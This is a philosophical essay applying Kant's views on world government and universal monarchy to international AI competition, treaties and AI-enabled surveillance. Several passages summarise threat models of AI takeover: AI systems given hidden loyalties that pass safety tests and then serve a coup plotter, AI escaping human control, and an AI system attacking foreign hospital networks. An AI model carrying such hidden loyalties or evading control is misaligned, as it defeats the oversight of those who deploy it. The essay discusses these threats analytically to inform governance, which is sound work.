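The debate so far concerns states' duties to one another. Ulas thinks this leaves out the strongest Kantian argument for world government, which comes from cosmopolitan right. Suppose an asylum seeker reaches a border and says they will die if sent back, but the state disagrees. Kant allows a state to turn strangers away only if doing so does not cause their death, but here the state itself decides whether that condition is met, so it is judge in its own case.

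A league does not solve this problem, because only states are members and stateless people are not represented, even indirectly. Ulas argues that adding a parliament of individuals and an international court would not be enough either, as long as states remain free to leave. A state that lost its case could withdraw and expel the applicant, who has no matching right to withdraw from the court's authority. This asymmetry violates the equality that is part of Kant's innate right to freedom. Ulas concludes that a minimal federal government, responsible for cosmopolitan right and perhaps nothing else, may be necessary.

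The argument depends on reading hospitality as a modest right of asylum, a reading some scholars reject. Even if the argument succeeds, it only identifies an institution that would treat states and foreigners as equals. It does not show that some states may force others to accept that institution. Kleingeld's objection to compulsion also applies here.

### Is competition over AI a state of nature?

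For Kant, parties are in a state of nature when they lack a common law and a common judge for what they do to one another. Two companies can therefore compete ruthlessly to build the best AI system without being in a state of nature, as long as the same courts enforce the same contracts and safety laws against both.

States often have no common court to settle disputes between them. Suppose a model developed in one country could help a stranger make a pathogen, or could break into foreign computer networks. If that country's government alone decides whether the risk is acceptable, and neighbouring states have no court where they can challenge the decision, the government is judging its own case. This is a state of nature in Kant's sense, even if nobody has hostile intentions. States were in this condition before they had AI, but AI gives them new ways to affect each other.

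The duty to leave the state of nature applies to AI. Kant's general principle, in the footnote at 8:349, is that all who can influence one another must belong to some civil constitution. He adds that even if only one party could physically affect the other, they would still be in a state of war. A country with no AI industry therefore has a claim against the few countries that lead in the technology.

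The claim has limits, because right protects freedom, not prosperity. If carpenters lose their customers because a foreign company uses AI to make cheaper furniture, nobody has wronged them in Kant's sense, but someone has wronged them if a foreign AI system shuts down their town's water supply.

On Kleingeld's reading, states owe each other something like Kant's congress for AI. This might be a standing body where one government can challenge another's plans for a dangerous system and get a reasoned judgement. States should also work towards enforceable common laws, but they do not have to submit to a world AI authority yet. Höffe and Laschet would ask for more, because they think peace requires some common power of enforcement. Neither view alone justifies one state in forcing another to join.

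The danger of AI may make each government's duty to leave the state of nature more pressing, but it does not justify compulsion by outsiders. Kant expected the move to a state of states to take thousands of years, and dangerous AI may not leave that much time. On Wyrębska-Đermanović's reading, his political advice depends on experience and can change with it. Kant lets rulers postpone certain reforms only because haste might defeat their purpose (8:347), so rulers lose that excuse if delay would defeat the purpose instead. Kleingeld's objection to compulsion would still apply, because it concerns who may legislate for a people, and a shorter deadline does not give outsiders that right.

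### A state that refuses to sign

Forcing a state under common laws is still very different from defending oneself against its AI. A household that refuses to join the neighbourhood association still may not let a fire on its land spread to the house next door. The neighbours may put out the fire, but this does not make the household a member.

Kant accepts that states have a right of defence against each other. Classics of Strategy's *Kant and the Birth of Modern Idealism* summarizes his 1797 view that a state which believes another has injured it may resort to force where no common legal authority exists. The footnote at 8:349 suggests a related limit, since it lets a lawless neighbour choose between joining a common legal order and moving away. States cannot move, but a government can remove the threat from an AI system, just as moving away would, by shutting the system down or containing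 it so that it cannot reach other countries. Kleingeld denies that the footnote's choice applies to states, although Kant's wording there covers "a person (or a people)". The right of defence does not depend on this dispute, since it responds to an injury or threat and not to a refusal to join.

Suppose fifteen states sign a treaty that caps the computing power used to train AI systems. The treaty creates a board that can lower the cap by majority vote. A sixteenth state, a republic, debates the treaty in its legislature and rejects it.

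At first the holdout trains large systems for medicine and weather forecasting under its own safety law, and nobody has evidence that they endanger other countries. The signatories may not force it to join, because its refusal injures no one and its citizens have decided for themselves which law to live under. The signatories are free to stop selling it chips, since Kant gives foreigners a right to propose trade, which their hosts may decline. But they may not blockade its ports to keep out chips that someone else is willing to sell it.

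Later, one of the holdout's AI systems begins breaking into hospital networks abroad, and the holdout's government will not stop the system. The signatories may now disable it, by force if necessary. They may not use the incident to make the holdout sign the treaty. They also may not punish the holdout for having stayed out, since Kant holds that punitive war between states is inconceivable when neither is the other's superior (8:347).

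Other states might have a stronger case against a signatory that secretly exceeded the cap than against the holdout. In the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant says that a state that violates public treaties threatens the freedom of all, and that other states may therefore unite to take away its power to do so, though they may not divide up its territory. The holdout has not violated a treaty, since it did not sign one.

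The hardest case arises before any harm occurs, when the holdout plans to train a much more powerful system and the two sides sincerely disagree about the risk. The signatories' scientists put the chance that it will escape human control and cause a catastrophe at one in a hundred, while the holdout's scientists put it at one in a million. Caranti raises the same difficulty about Ripstein's account of self-defence. If no independent party can judge whether an act threatens another state, each side decides for itself.

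A congress would help here even without the power to coerce, because the holdout could submit this one dispute to arbitration without accepting the board's authority over all its future systems. The signatories may reasonably demand this, provided they submit their own projects to the same test. An alliance that restricted others while exempting its members would violate the equality that Kant's idea of freedom requires. If the holdout refuses even arbitration, the question becomes whether fear of a rising power can justify a preventive attack. Kant examines this question through his publicity principle.

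Much depends on what the signatories count as a danger. If they treat every large AI system as a threat, defending themselves will mean inspecting the holdout's data centres indefinitely and approving each project in advance. The holdout's citizens would then live under the board's rules without a vote on the board. This would in effect force the holdout to join, so Kant's argument against compelling states would apply in full.

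## One power outgrowing the rest through AI

At 8:367, Kant warns against the fusion of states "by one power overgrowing the rest". A country or company that got far enough ahead in AI could literally outgrow the others, without anyone signing a treaty. An international AI agency would be different, because it would have no economy of its own and its members would supply all its inspectors and soldiers.

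Writers on AI call a lead of this size a decisive advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as technological and other superiority "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The research organisation Forethought adopts this definition in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The definition covers any state able to dominate the world, even one that leaves its neighbours alone, but those neighbours would be free only for as long as that state chose.

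### Growth that feeds on itself

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. The world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the best AI models have improved as if the computing power used to train them grew more than thirtyfold each year. Once AI systems do about as much research as people do, total research effort begins to grow at the faster pace. The resulting technology includes robots that build factories that build more robots, so industrial output might double every few years or even every few months. The argument assumes that AI can do researchers' work and that countries do not agree to slow down.

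If two economies both double every year, the ratio between their sizes stays the same, so fast growth alone does not help the leader. Forethought's argument therefore depends on growth speeding up as an economy gets bigger. Forethought expects this to happen once output can buy more AI and robots, which in turn produce more output, though it concedes that most economists expect no great acceleration. Its model puts a country's output after t years at Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate in this model is k times current output, so a country that is twice as large has twice the growth rate.

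If k = 0.01, two countries with starting outputs of 2 and 1 grow at first by 2 percent and 1 percent a year. After forty years their outputs are 10 and about 1.7. After forty-nine years they are 100 and about 2. The formula makes the larger country's output infinite in year fifty, so it can only describe the period before physical limits set in.

Trade weakens the argument, because the smaller countries can pool their economies. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and a country would need more than half to outgrow all the others combined. Forethought thinks an AI lead might take the United States that far, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and the United States and its allies together already have more than half. The leader would also need goods it cannot make at home, such as the Dutch company ASML's machines for printing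 advanced chips, so it would probably have to loosen its trade ties gradually.

The most serious difficulty is that other countries copy the leader's technology. American AI systems would earn the most by directing existing workers and machines abroad, for example in German factories, but the new robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban some of its own companies' most profitable sales. Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* tentatively concludes that the leading country could do so, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop the copying. A commenter on the version posted to the LessWrong forum replies that leaks would stop once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the secrets. That may be true of research secrets, but a foreign buyer could still learn how a robot is built by taking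 it apart.

A company would find it harder than a country to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought imagines a company that monopolises the best AI and acquires $1 trillion worth of machines and factories, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. To overtake the world in nine months, before rivals catch up, the company would have to double its machines and factories every month (2⁹ = 512). The essay originally described this as unlikely and estimated a doubling time of about a year, but a later note in it describes such speed as more plausible. The company's own government would also have strong reasons to step in.

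### Armies and coups

Rulers today depend on other people, who can refuse to fire on a crowd or quietly ignore an order. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a dictator whose army, police and civil service consisted of obedient AI systems would no longer need anyone's support. Such a dictator could also send the army abroad, and its size would be limited by factory output instead of the number of recruits. To conquer the world, the dictator would still need a way to counter other states' nuclear weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention one possibility, a missile defence so effective that its owner could strike first without fearing retaliation, but no state has one.

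*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a few people might seize a state from inside. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. The head of an AI project could give military robots a hidden loyalty, so that they pass every safety test and then obey that person during the coup. Or insiders could keep the strongest AI for themselves and use its skill at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power step by step. The argument depends on AI surpassing human experts at these tasks. Open and hidden loyalties are also dangerous only if governments put AI in charge of weapons and offices without checking whom it obeys.

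A coup gives the plotters one country, so it leads to universal monarchy only if that country is already far ahead of the others or gets far ahead afterwards. The coup could itself help the country get ahead. Forethought points out that a group that ran the American economy through obedient AI could block the sales that spread technology abroad, which an ordinary government might never manage.

### Bostrom's singleton

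In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and to control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. However it came to power and however it governs, such an agency qualifies, so a singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom also counts a moral code, provided that people follow and enforce it widely enough to coordinate the whole world.

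Kant's categories don't match Bostrom's category of a singleton, because a universal monarchy is defined partly by how it arose. The empire Kant describes at 8:367 would not be a singleton, because it cannot control its provinces and collapses from within. A world republic would be one if its common authority could defeat any rebellion, but not if its members kept armies strong enough to let them leave. An AI authority that only inspected data centres would fall well short, since it would control neither taxes nor territory. Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually. Even if he is right, the singleton might not be despotic in Kant's sense.

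### How closely these cases fit Kant's warning

Kant's universal monarch has absorbed the other states without their consent and has no rival left. It both makes and carries out the laws, so no common law binds it.

A country that outgrew the world through research and trade would only partly fit Kant's description. It need not attack anyone or break any international norm, and falling behind a richer neighbour is not an injury in Kant's sense. The wrong begins when the leading country gives orders to others. Suppose a small country runs its hospitals and power stations on AI from the leading country, which threatens to switch it off unless the small country's parliament repeals a law. The small country keeps its parliament, but its citizens no longer make its laws. Kant's word "fusion" suggests that the absorbed states disappear, which has not happened here. The case does fit the broader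 eighteenth-century usage that Fang cites, in which a universal monarch is a power able to intervene coercively everywhere.

According to the Kant Lexicon's entry *Despotism*, Kant traces all political authority to the united will of the people, and the executive is only the sovereign's organ. Foreigners would have no part in the leading country's united will. Even if that country kept its legislature and executive apart at home, its government would both write and enforce the rules for foreigners, with no court above it.

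A company's directors both make its rules and carry them out, which is harmless while a state's laws bind them. If the company became more powerful than every state, everyone would be subject to people who held both powers.

The closest match to the world state Kant objected to is a small group that has seized the leading country. It would already rule its own people by force and could extend that rule to others. It would make the laws and also command the machines that enforced them. A treaty body that states had freely created would not have absorbed any of them, but whether it had the other features would depend on its design.

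### Would a republic's lead be different?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that refusing to build AI either deprives people of its benefits or, as *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) puts it, "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". One could go further than Amodei and object to Kant that, if some power is going to dominate, a republic with elections and independent courts would surely be better than a dictatorship, and might use its advantage only to keep the peace.

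Kant hopes that a powerful and enlightened people will form a republic, because other states could then form a federation with it (8:356). But they would join freely and remain independent.

The Kantian reply to the objection is that a state is a republic only in relation to its own citizens. Kleingeld notes that Kant understands a state as individuals organising themselves politically, and does not regard its rights as independent of theirs. People abroad have not organised themselves under the leading republic's constitution. When Britain ruled India, for example, India elected no members of the British parliament. Suppose the leading republic ordered another country to replace its judges with a more accurate AI system. Even if the verdicts improved, the republic would be imposing its own conception of the good on people who had not agreed to it. Kant thought this kind of paternal government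 the most despotic.

This reply is weaker against a republic that only disables foreign AI systems that threaten other countries, because the republic would be protecting freedom rather than imposing a way of life. It would still be judging its own case, though. If the only choice were between domination by a republic and by a dictator, a Kantian could prefer the republic without thinking it had a right to rule foreigners.

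In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage, and why anyone assumes that the United States would still control AI that powerful. The republic might also change while pursuing dominance. It would have to restrict its own companies and perhaps shut out friendly democracies, which Forethought expects to conflict with many Americans' values. A government able to impose these restrictions might be much less republican than the one that began the pursuit.

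### How large the leads are in late 2026

Judging by the public evidence, nobody seems close to a decisive advantage. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writes of a world with "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI. The clearest measurements concern open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the public frontier, meaning that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

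Other measurements give longer lags. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI put the average lag for 2026 at four months in May, and in October it found a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers cannot train on questions they have never seen, so the larger figure is probably more accurate.

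Reports disagree about whether China is catching up with the United States in AI. In September, ABC News reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) that China was closing the gap. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might end up as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls.

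These lags are short, but they may understate the leaders' advantage. Raschka compares only models that the public can use, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A rival who downloads a model also needs chips to run it, and may have far fewer of them. Most importantly, the same lag in months means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If AI did compress a century of progress into a decade, a three-month lead would equal thirty months of progress at the old pace.

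### If states refuse a world authority

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two ways a global government might arise, and say that either kind could last for a very long time. The major powers could agree to create one, or a single country or coalition could become so much stronger than everyone else combined that it governed the world in practice. Refusing a treaty prevents only the first, so someone who rejects a world AI authority for fear of despotism still has to explain what will stop one power from outgrowing the rest. If nothing does, the outcome will be closer to Kant's universal monarchy than a world AI authority would have been.

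Bostrom suggests that a singleton created in advance could share benefits more fairly than one that emerges from a single actor's technological lead. This counts in favour of creating one only if such a lead is likely and no milder measure would prevent it. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose milder measures, such as spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

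Open-weight models already spread AI in this way, but they also spread dangerous abilities. Epoch AI reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Governments that restrict such models to prevent attacks increase the leaders' lead, but without restrictions more people will be able to carry out the attacks that make a world authority seem necessary.

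## Does AI remove the limits on how large a state can be?

Kant's premise that laws lose force as a government expands was common in the eighteenth century. The French jurist Montesquieu argued in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that a republic needs a small territory and a monarchy a medium-sized one, while a large empire needs a despot. He reasoned that the ruler of a large empire must decide quickly because orders take a long time to reach distant provinces, and that only fear keeps the governors there from neglecting those orders. Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote in *The Social Contract* (1762) that governing becomes harder over long distances, as a weight becomes heavier at the end of a longer lever. Each district and province needs its own administration, which the people must pay for. The rulers are too busy to see anything for themselves, so clerks govern the state.

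Montesquieu explains how weak laws lead to despotism, a step Kant leaves out at 8:367. In Montesquieu's empire, the ruler governs by fear because the law arrives too slowly to be enough on its own.

In modern terms, a large state has trouble with information, loyalty and manpower. News from the provinces reaches the capital late or distorted. Officials have their own aims, such as promotion or a quiet life, and can pursue them more easily when nobody at the centre is watching. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The ruler also needs many people willing to carry out orders, including cruel ones.

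AI might ease all of these difficulties. Molly Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, suggests in Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that a government could get its information from machines instead of people with different incentives. A ruler with the obedient AI soldiers and police that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would also no longer need people willing to do those jobs.

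### An illustration with layers of officials

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much size might matter. Suppose every official directs ten subordinates, and the citizens are the bottom layer. Seven layers below the ruler then reach 10 million people (10⁷), about the population of Portugal, and ten layers reach 10 billion (10¹⁰), more than the world's 8 billion. Suppose also that each layer passes on a share p of its instructions intact and loses or distorts the rest. After n layers, a share pⁿ arrives intact.

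| Share each layer passes on intact | Arrives in a state of 10 million (7 layers) | Arrives in a state of 8 billion (10 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 35% |
| 99% | 93% | 90% |

If each layer of officials passes on 90 percent of the instructions it receives, about 27 percent fewer instructions get through in the world state than in the small state. At 99 percent, only 3 percent fewer get through, so size makes little difference. AI could also reduce the number of layers. If it allowed each official to direct a hundred subordinates instead of ten, five layers would reach everyone on earth, and 59 percent of instructions would arrive even if each layer still lost a tenth.

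In the model, size is only a small disadvantage even without AI, because a population 800 times larger needs only three more layers. But the model covers only orders going down, not reports coming up, and it assumes that people at the bottom obey. It treats every lost instruction as a failure, although a sensible local official may improve a bad order by ignoring part of it, and an order that arrives intact may still be wrong for the place. It also assumes that each layer makes separate mistakes. If a thousand district officers all rely on the same AI system, they may all misread an order in the same way, rather than in many different ways.

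### Police, censors and courts

The most careful measurement of AI's effect on political control is of an older technology, facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined almost 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. It found that police forces bought more facial recognition after unrest. Simply comparing unrest in places with more and less police AI is therefore misleading, because the places with the most police AI often had the most unrest to begin with.

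Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but has nothing to do with earlier police purchases. They estimated how much unrest particular weather conditions usually bring, then checked whether the same conditions brought less where the police already had more AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in the police's stock of AI cut the weather's effect on unrest by a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by half. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies.

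Police forces that bought the technology also hired fewer people a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. AI therefore reduced both the number of protests and the number of officials the state needed. One contract with a city police department in Heilongjiang province required a system covering at least 30 million people, three times the population of the small state in the illustration.

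The estimate of a quarter has a wide margin of error, from almost nothing to about a half. The places with more police AI may also differ in ways the study could not measure, though it tested several possible differences, including past unrest and the career incentives of local leaders. Beraja and colleagues do not think China owes its stability mainly to AI.

Language models have since extended automated monitoring from faces to text. *The party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, tested Chinese models and examined procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements. It found that the Chinese Communist Party uses AI to automate censorship and to suppress dissent before it spreads. According to Yeung's *China's censorship and surveillance were already intense. AI is turbocharging those systems*, the report also describes tools that predict demonstrations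 and monitor prisoners' moods.

The party is also pushing courts to let AI recommend judgments and sentences, according to the Human Rights Foundation's summary of the same research. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China AI Justice Atlas* records the Supreme People's Court's plan for every court to use AI tools by the end of 2025 and for AI to be fully part of the judicial process by 2030. These plans matter for Kant's premise because a law's force in a remote province depends partly on the judges there. If every judge starts from the same recommended sentence, those judges are more likely to apply the law as the capital intends.

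Governments without a large AI industry can buy similar systems. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites a March study that found 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, including over $470 million by Nigeria. Some parts of these systems are now cheap. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) notes that state surveillance systems already use abilities found in ordinary chatbots, such as sorting texts, mapping who knows whom and writing code.

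Spending and adoption do not show that control has improved, and even the savings are uncertain. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) holds that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of surveillance. But Law (2026), in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, finds it unclear whether AI has made China's internal security cheaper overall. One estimate put internal security spending at 1,332 billion yuan in 2019, more than the official military budget. AI tools first scan what people write, but human censors still judge the ambiguous cases. Jennifer Pan, who studies political communication in China, says in the interview with Truex that AI also produces far more text for the censors to read, so their work might not shrink.

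### What frightened subjects do not tell their rulers

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI might turn a dictator's wish to gather all information in one place from a weakness into an advantage. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) reject this in *Spirals of Delusion*. Farrell (2023) summarises their argument in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*: officials whose careers depend on a number will falsify it, and an AI system trained on false numbers will produce false conclusions. Every government has this problem to some degree, but democracies have critics who can point out the mistakes. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* describes a related trap, in which a ruler who represses people has more to lose if the regime falls, and so picks loyal subordinates over competent ones and makes worse decisions.

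Subjects distort the data as well. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang argues that the more a state represses people, the less its AI can learn from what they say, and calls this the "authoritarian data problem". To test this, Yang scored 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo with a censorship model that a Chinese social media company used. Farrell reports that training on more censored posts barely improved such a model, because people had already stopped writing the things it had to recognise, but that adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it considerably.

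If a world state censored everyone, its censors would have no new uncensored writing to learn from, because there would be no foreign platform like Twitter. Only a world state would have this weakness, since even the largest ordinary empire has neighbours whose people speak more freely. The weakness may be modest, though. Law notes that foreign posts help only partly, because people in China use different slang and codes. A world state could also keep a collection of posts from before the censorship began, but it would gradually go out of date.

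*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues on statistical grounds that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach", even when the data are accurate. Suppose ten people in a population of a million are real opponents of the regime, and a system classifies 99 percent of people correctly. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. If the police pursue everyone on the list, they create resentment, and if they make the system less sensitive, they miss real opponents.

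A despot does not need perfect detection, which may be impossible. A second check with the same error rate would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 100 if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. AI systems could make those 10,000 checks quickly, whereas human analysts would take a long time. The argument also does not show that large states are at a disadvantage, because the system flags 1 percent of innocent people whether the state has a million subjects or 8 billion, and the larger state has proportionally more police.

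The evidence about local officials is more relevant to how large a state can be. During the pandemic, China gave each person a coloured health code that determined whether they could travel. In 2022, customers of failing rural banks in Henan province planned to protest, and local officials reportedly turned the customers' codes red to keep them at home. The technology worked as designed, but the officials used a national health system to protect themselves from a local scandal. A more powerful system might have made such misuse easier, unless the central government could also monitor how officials used it.

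If AI replaced the officials, their careers and private loyalties would no longer matter, but the ruler would depend on the AI. Censorship can make such systems worse at ordinary work. Roberts told Truex that the Chinese model DeepSeek refused some questions about Chinese legal documents and answered others wrongly. When Pan used it to plan a visit to the Great Wall, it deleted the entire conversation, including the information on tickets and opening times, because Mao Zedong had come up. A ministry that used a similar model to summarise complaints from the provinces might never see the most serious ones.

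Disobedience would also take a different form. When a governor rebels, the emperor loses one province, and the other governors can help to win it back. If every province runs on copies of one AI system, a fault in that system, or a hidden loyalty of the kind that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, would affect all of them at once. The ruler would face fewer small betrayals but might lose everything in a single one. This gives a world state a new way to fail suddenly, but it does not support Kant's claim that law weakens with size, because a small state that relied on one system would run the same risk.

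### Hayek's argument about local knowledge

The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that governments misunderstand their subjects even when nobody lies to them. To count and tax people, officials reduce a complicated society to a few categories, then reorganise the society to fit them. Scott's opening example is German forestry, in which foresters who measured a forest only by its timber replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single kind of tree. The first generation grew well, but later ones did badly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, insects and fungi that kept the soil fertile.

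AI weakens part of this argument. Officials simplified because a clerk with a ledger could not handle anything more complicated, while an AI system can keep track of every tree. But someone still has to decide what the system should aim for, and a forest managed perfectly for timber may fail for the same reason as before.

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument against central planning in 1945. A good economic decision depends on facts scattered among millions of people, such as which lorry is making a half-empty journey today or which shop has spare stock. Much of this knowledge is out of date by the time a planner hears of it, and some is skill that people cannot put into words. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide. If this is right, a world government that tried to direct everything from one place would govern badly, however loyal its officials were.

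Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) reply in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI changes the facts Hayek relied on. AI can turn local skill into data by learning from recordings of how experts work, and it can process far more data than any human planner. Hayek's shopkeeper knew the customers better than a distant executive could, but analysts at Walmart's headquarters can now use data from every till to learn which customers want peppermint ice cream.

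Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model this with a headquarters and two local managers, such as the managers of two cafés in a chain. People put more effort into a business if they own its equipment, because they could still earn something from it if they fell out with their partners. When a manager's knowledge can't be transferred, the café's ovens are useless to headquarters without the manager, so total output is higher if the manager owns them, which is Hayek's conclusion. Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters can own both the ovens and the knowledge, and total output may be higher if it does, because it can coordinate the two cafés.

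When headquarters directs both cafés together, a manager's extra effort becomes λ times as valuable. Without headquarters, the manager could obtain only a share, α, of that effort's ordinary value. Central ownership is certain to produce more if λ > 1 + 3α. For example, if managers could obtain a fifth of the value alone (α = 0.2), coordination would have to make their effort more than 1.6 times as valuable to guarantee this. If they could obtain nothing alone, any gain from coordination would be enough.

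The economist Daron Acemoglu doubts that AI can capture all the knowledge Hayek had in mind. In a 2023 Khaleej Times column, *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, he quotes Hayek's remark that such knowledge by its nature "cannot enter into statistics", which implies that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with it. This argument is less convincing against a system that learns directly from recordings and sensors and doesn't need compiled statistics. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig seem to be right about lorries, stock and ice cream.

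The argument is weaker if it is extended from companies to despotic governments. Unlike Walmart's customers, who have no reason to hide which ice cream they like, a despot's subjects have good reason to hide what they think of the despot. AI might therefore solve Hayek's problem for the economy but not for politics, and a world government with detailed knowledge of its economy could still fail to foresee a revolt.

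### If the premise about size is false

A government can survive bad information. A commenter on Farrell's post points out that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, relying for most of that time only on informants and reports from local officials. A world state would also have no foreign enemy to take advantage of its mistakes. So if AI lets orders reach the provinces intact, Kant can no longer argue that a universal monarchy must fall into anarchy because its laws are too weak to hold it together.

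If AI makes the whole earth governable, Kant's 1797 objection that a world republic would be too large to govern also fails. People who want a world AI authority can then claim that one of his own reasons for settling for a league no longer applies.

AI does less to answer Kant's charge of despotism. Some of the oppression he feared would disappear. A provincial governor could not take a third of the harvest if the capital's AI collected exactly the tenth that the law required, and Montesquieu's emperor would not need terror to make up for slow messengers. But despotism in Kant's sense depends on how a ruler governs, not on how quickly or accurately orders are carried out. Even a perfectly collected tax of a tenth is despotic if the ruler imposed it for private ends and nobody could object.

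Fang likewise separates the problem of governing a large state, which technology can solve, from the problem of making people care about decisions taken far from their lives, which it may not solve. Rulers also have more money and stronger motives than ordinary people to use new technology. AI may therefore give a world government more control over its subjects without giving them more influence over it.

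Such a despotism could last much longer than the one Kant described. He expected that one to break up, which would give its subjects a way out, though a violent one. If AI prevents the breakup, that way out is gone, and Kant would have to make a harder comparison, between centuries of peace under a despot and recurring war between free states.

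## What restrains a ruler who has no rivals

Even if AI could carry a world government's orders intact to every village, Kant would have grounds to expect despotism, because he thought rulers behave better when they have neighbours to fear. Fang extends this into an argument against any world state, including a republican one that states join freely, and adds that its citizens would stop paying attention to what their government did. Other critics of world government point out that nobody could leave a world state.

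### Rivalry between states

In *Conjectural Beginning of Human History*, Kant writes that "the danger of war is still today the sole thing that moderates despotism" (8:120). A state needs wealth to be powerful, and people who lack freedom do not start the businesses that create wealth. In *Idea for a Universal History*, he likewise argues that a ruler who restricts civil freedom damages commerce and so weakens the state against its neighbours (8:27–28). On Fang's reading, people who may trade freely also become better informed and begin to press for reform, which makes them harder to rule despotically, even if the despot only wanted a bigger army.

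The ruler of a world state could accept poverty in exchange for obedience. Kant does not give this reason in his warnings of 1793 and 1795. He comes closest in 1786, when he says China has no powerful enemy to fear and has therefore lost every trace of freedom (8:121). China is a poor example, because the Mongols conquered it in the thirteenth century and the Manchus in the seventeenth.

The historian Walter Scheidel makes a better case in *Escape from Rome* (2019). After the Roman Empire fell, nobody ruled most of Europe again for long, whereas one dynasty after another reunited China. Scheidel argues that Europe's lasting division helps to explain its later growth and representative institutions. Rulers at war had to bargain for money, and they could not stop inventors and dissidents from moving to a rival state. The English parliament gained much of its power because kings kept asking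 it to pay for wars. Defeat has also pushed despots into reform. Prussia began to abolish serfdom in 1807, a year after Napoleon crushed its army, and Russia did so in 1861, five years after it lost the Crimean War.

But rivalry between states has also rewarded coercion. In China's Warring States period, the kingdom of Qin registered its population, conscripted it on a huge scale and punished households for their neighbours' crimes. By 221 BCE it had absorbed its rivals, so competition had produced something close to a universal monarchy. Poland adopted a reforming constitution in 1791, and within five years its neighbours had divided the whole country among themselves.

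Whether competition between states pushes a ruler toward freedom or coercion seems to depend on what makes a state strong at the time. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), points out that Stalin acquired nuclear weapons remarkably fast by making them the first priority of the Soviet economy. Coercion works well for goals that a ruler can reach by concentrating labour and materials. Kant's argument is stronger where wealth depends on initiative that nobody can command, but even there economic freedom may not lead to political freedom. China, for example, freed much of its economy after 1978 but kept one-party rule.

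Europe's division also led to wars. The Thirty Years' War killed millions of people and the two world wars killed tens of millions. Kant conceded that war, and above all the constant preparation for it, causes the greatest evils that civilised peoples suffer (8:121). He hoped that a league would end the wars and keep the states separate. But if the danger of war moderates despots, a successful league would remove that restraint almost as surely as a world state would. Only competition for trade and influence would remain, and the members of a world republic could compete for those too.

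### A public that pays attention

Fang puts more weight on public criticism. Kant thinks human beings need a master to stop them abusing their freedom, but any master would be a human being who also needs one (8:23). His remedy is freedom of speech, which he calls "the sole palladium of the people's rights" (8:304), meaning their only safeguard. People who argue in public learn to judge laws for themselves, and a ruler who meets the same objection everywhere comes under pressure to reform. People need not be virtuous to take part, since Kant expects love of honour and self-interest to motivate them.

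Fang argues that both motives would be too weak in a world state. The government would be far away, and its laws would be too general for people to see how they were affected. A fisherman might go to a meeting about his harbour, but he would be unlikely to read a draft world law on marine resources, even if it would eventually close the harbour. A few intellectuals might still object, but the ruler could ignore them because there would be no general opposition to support them.

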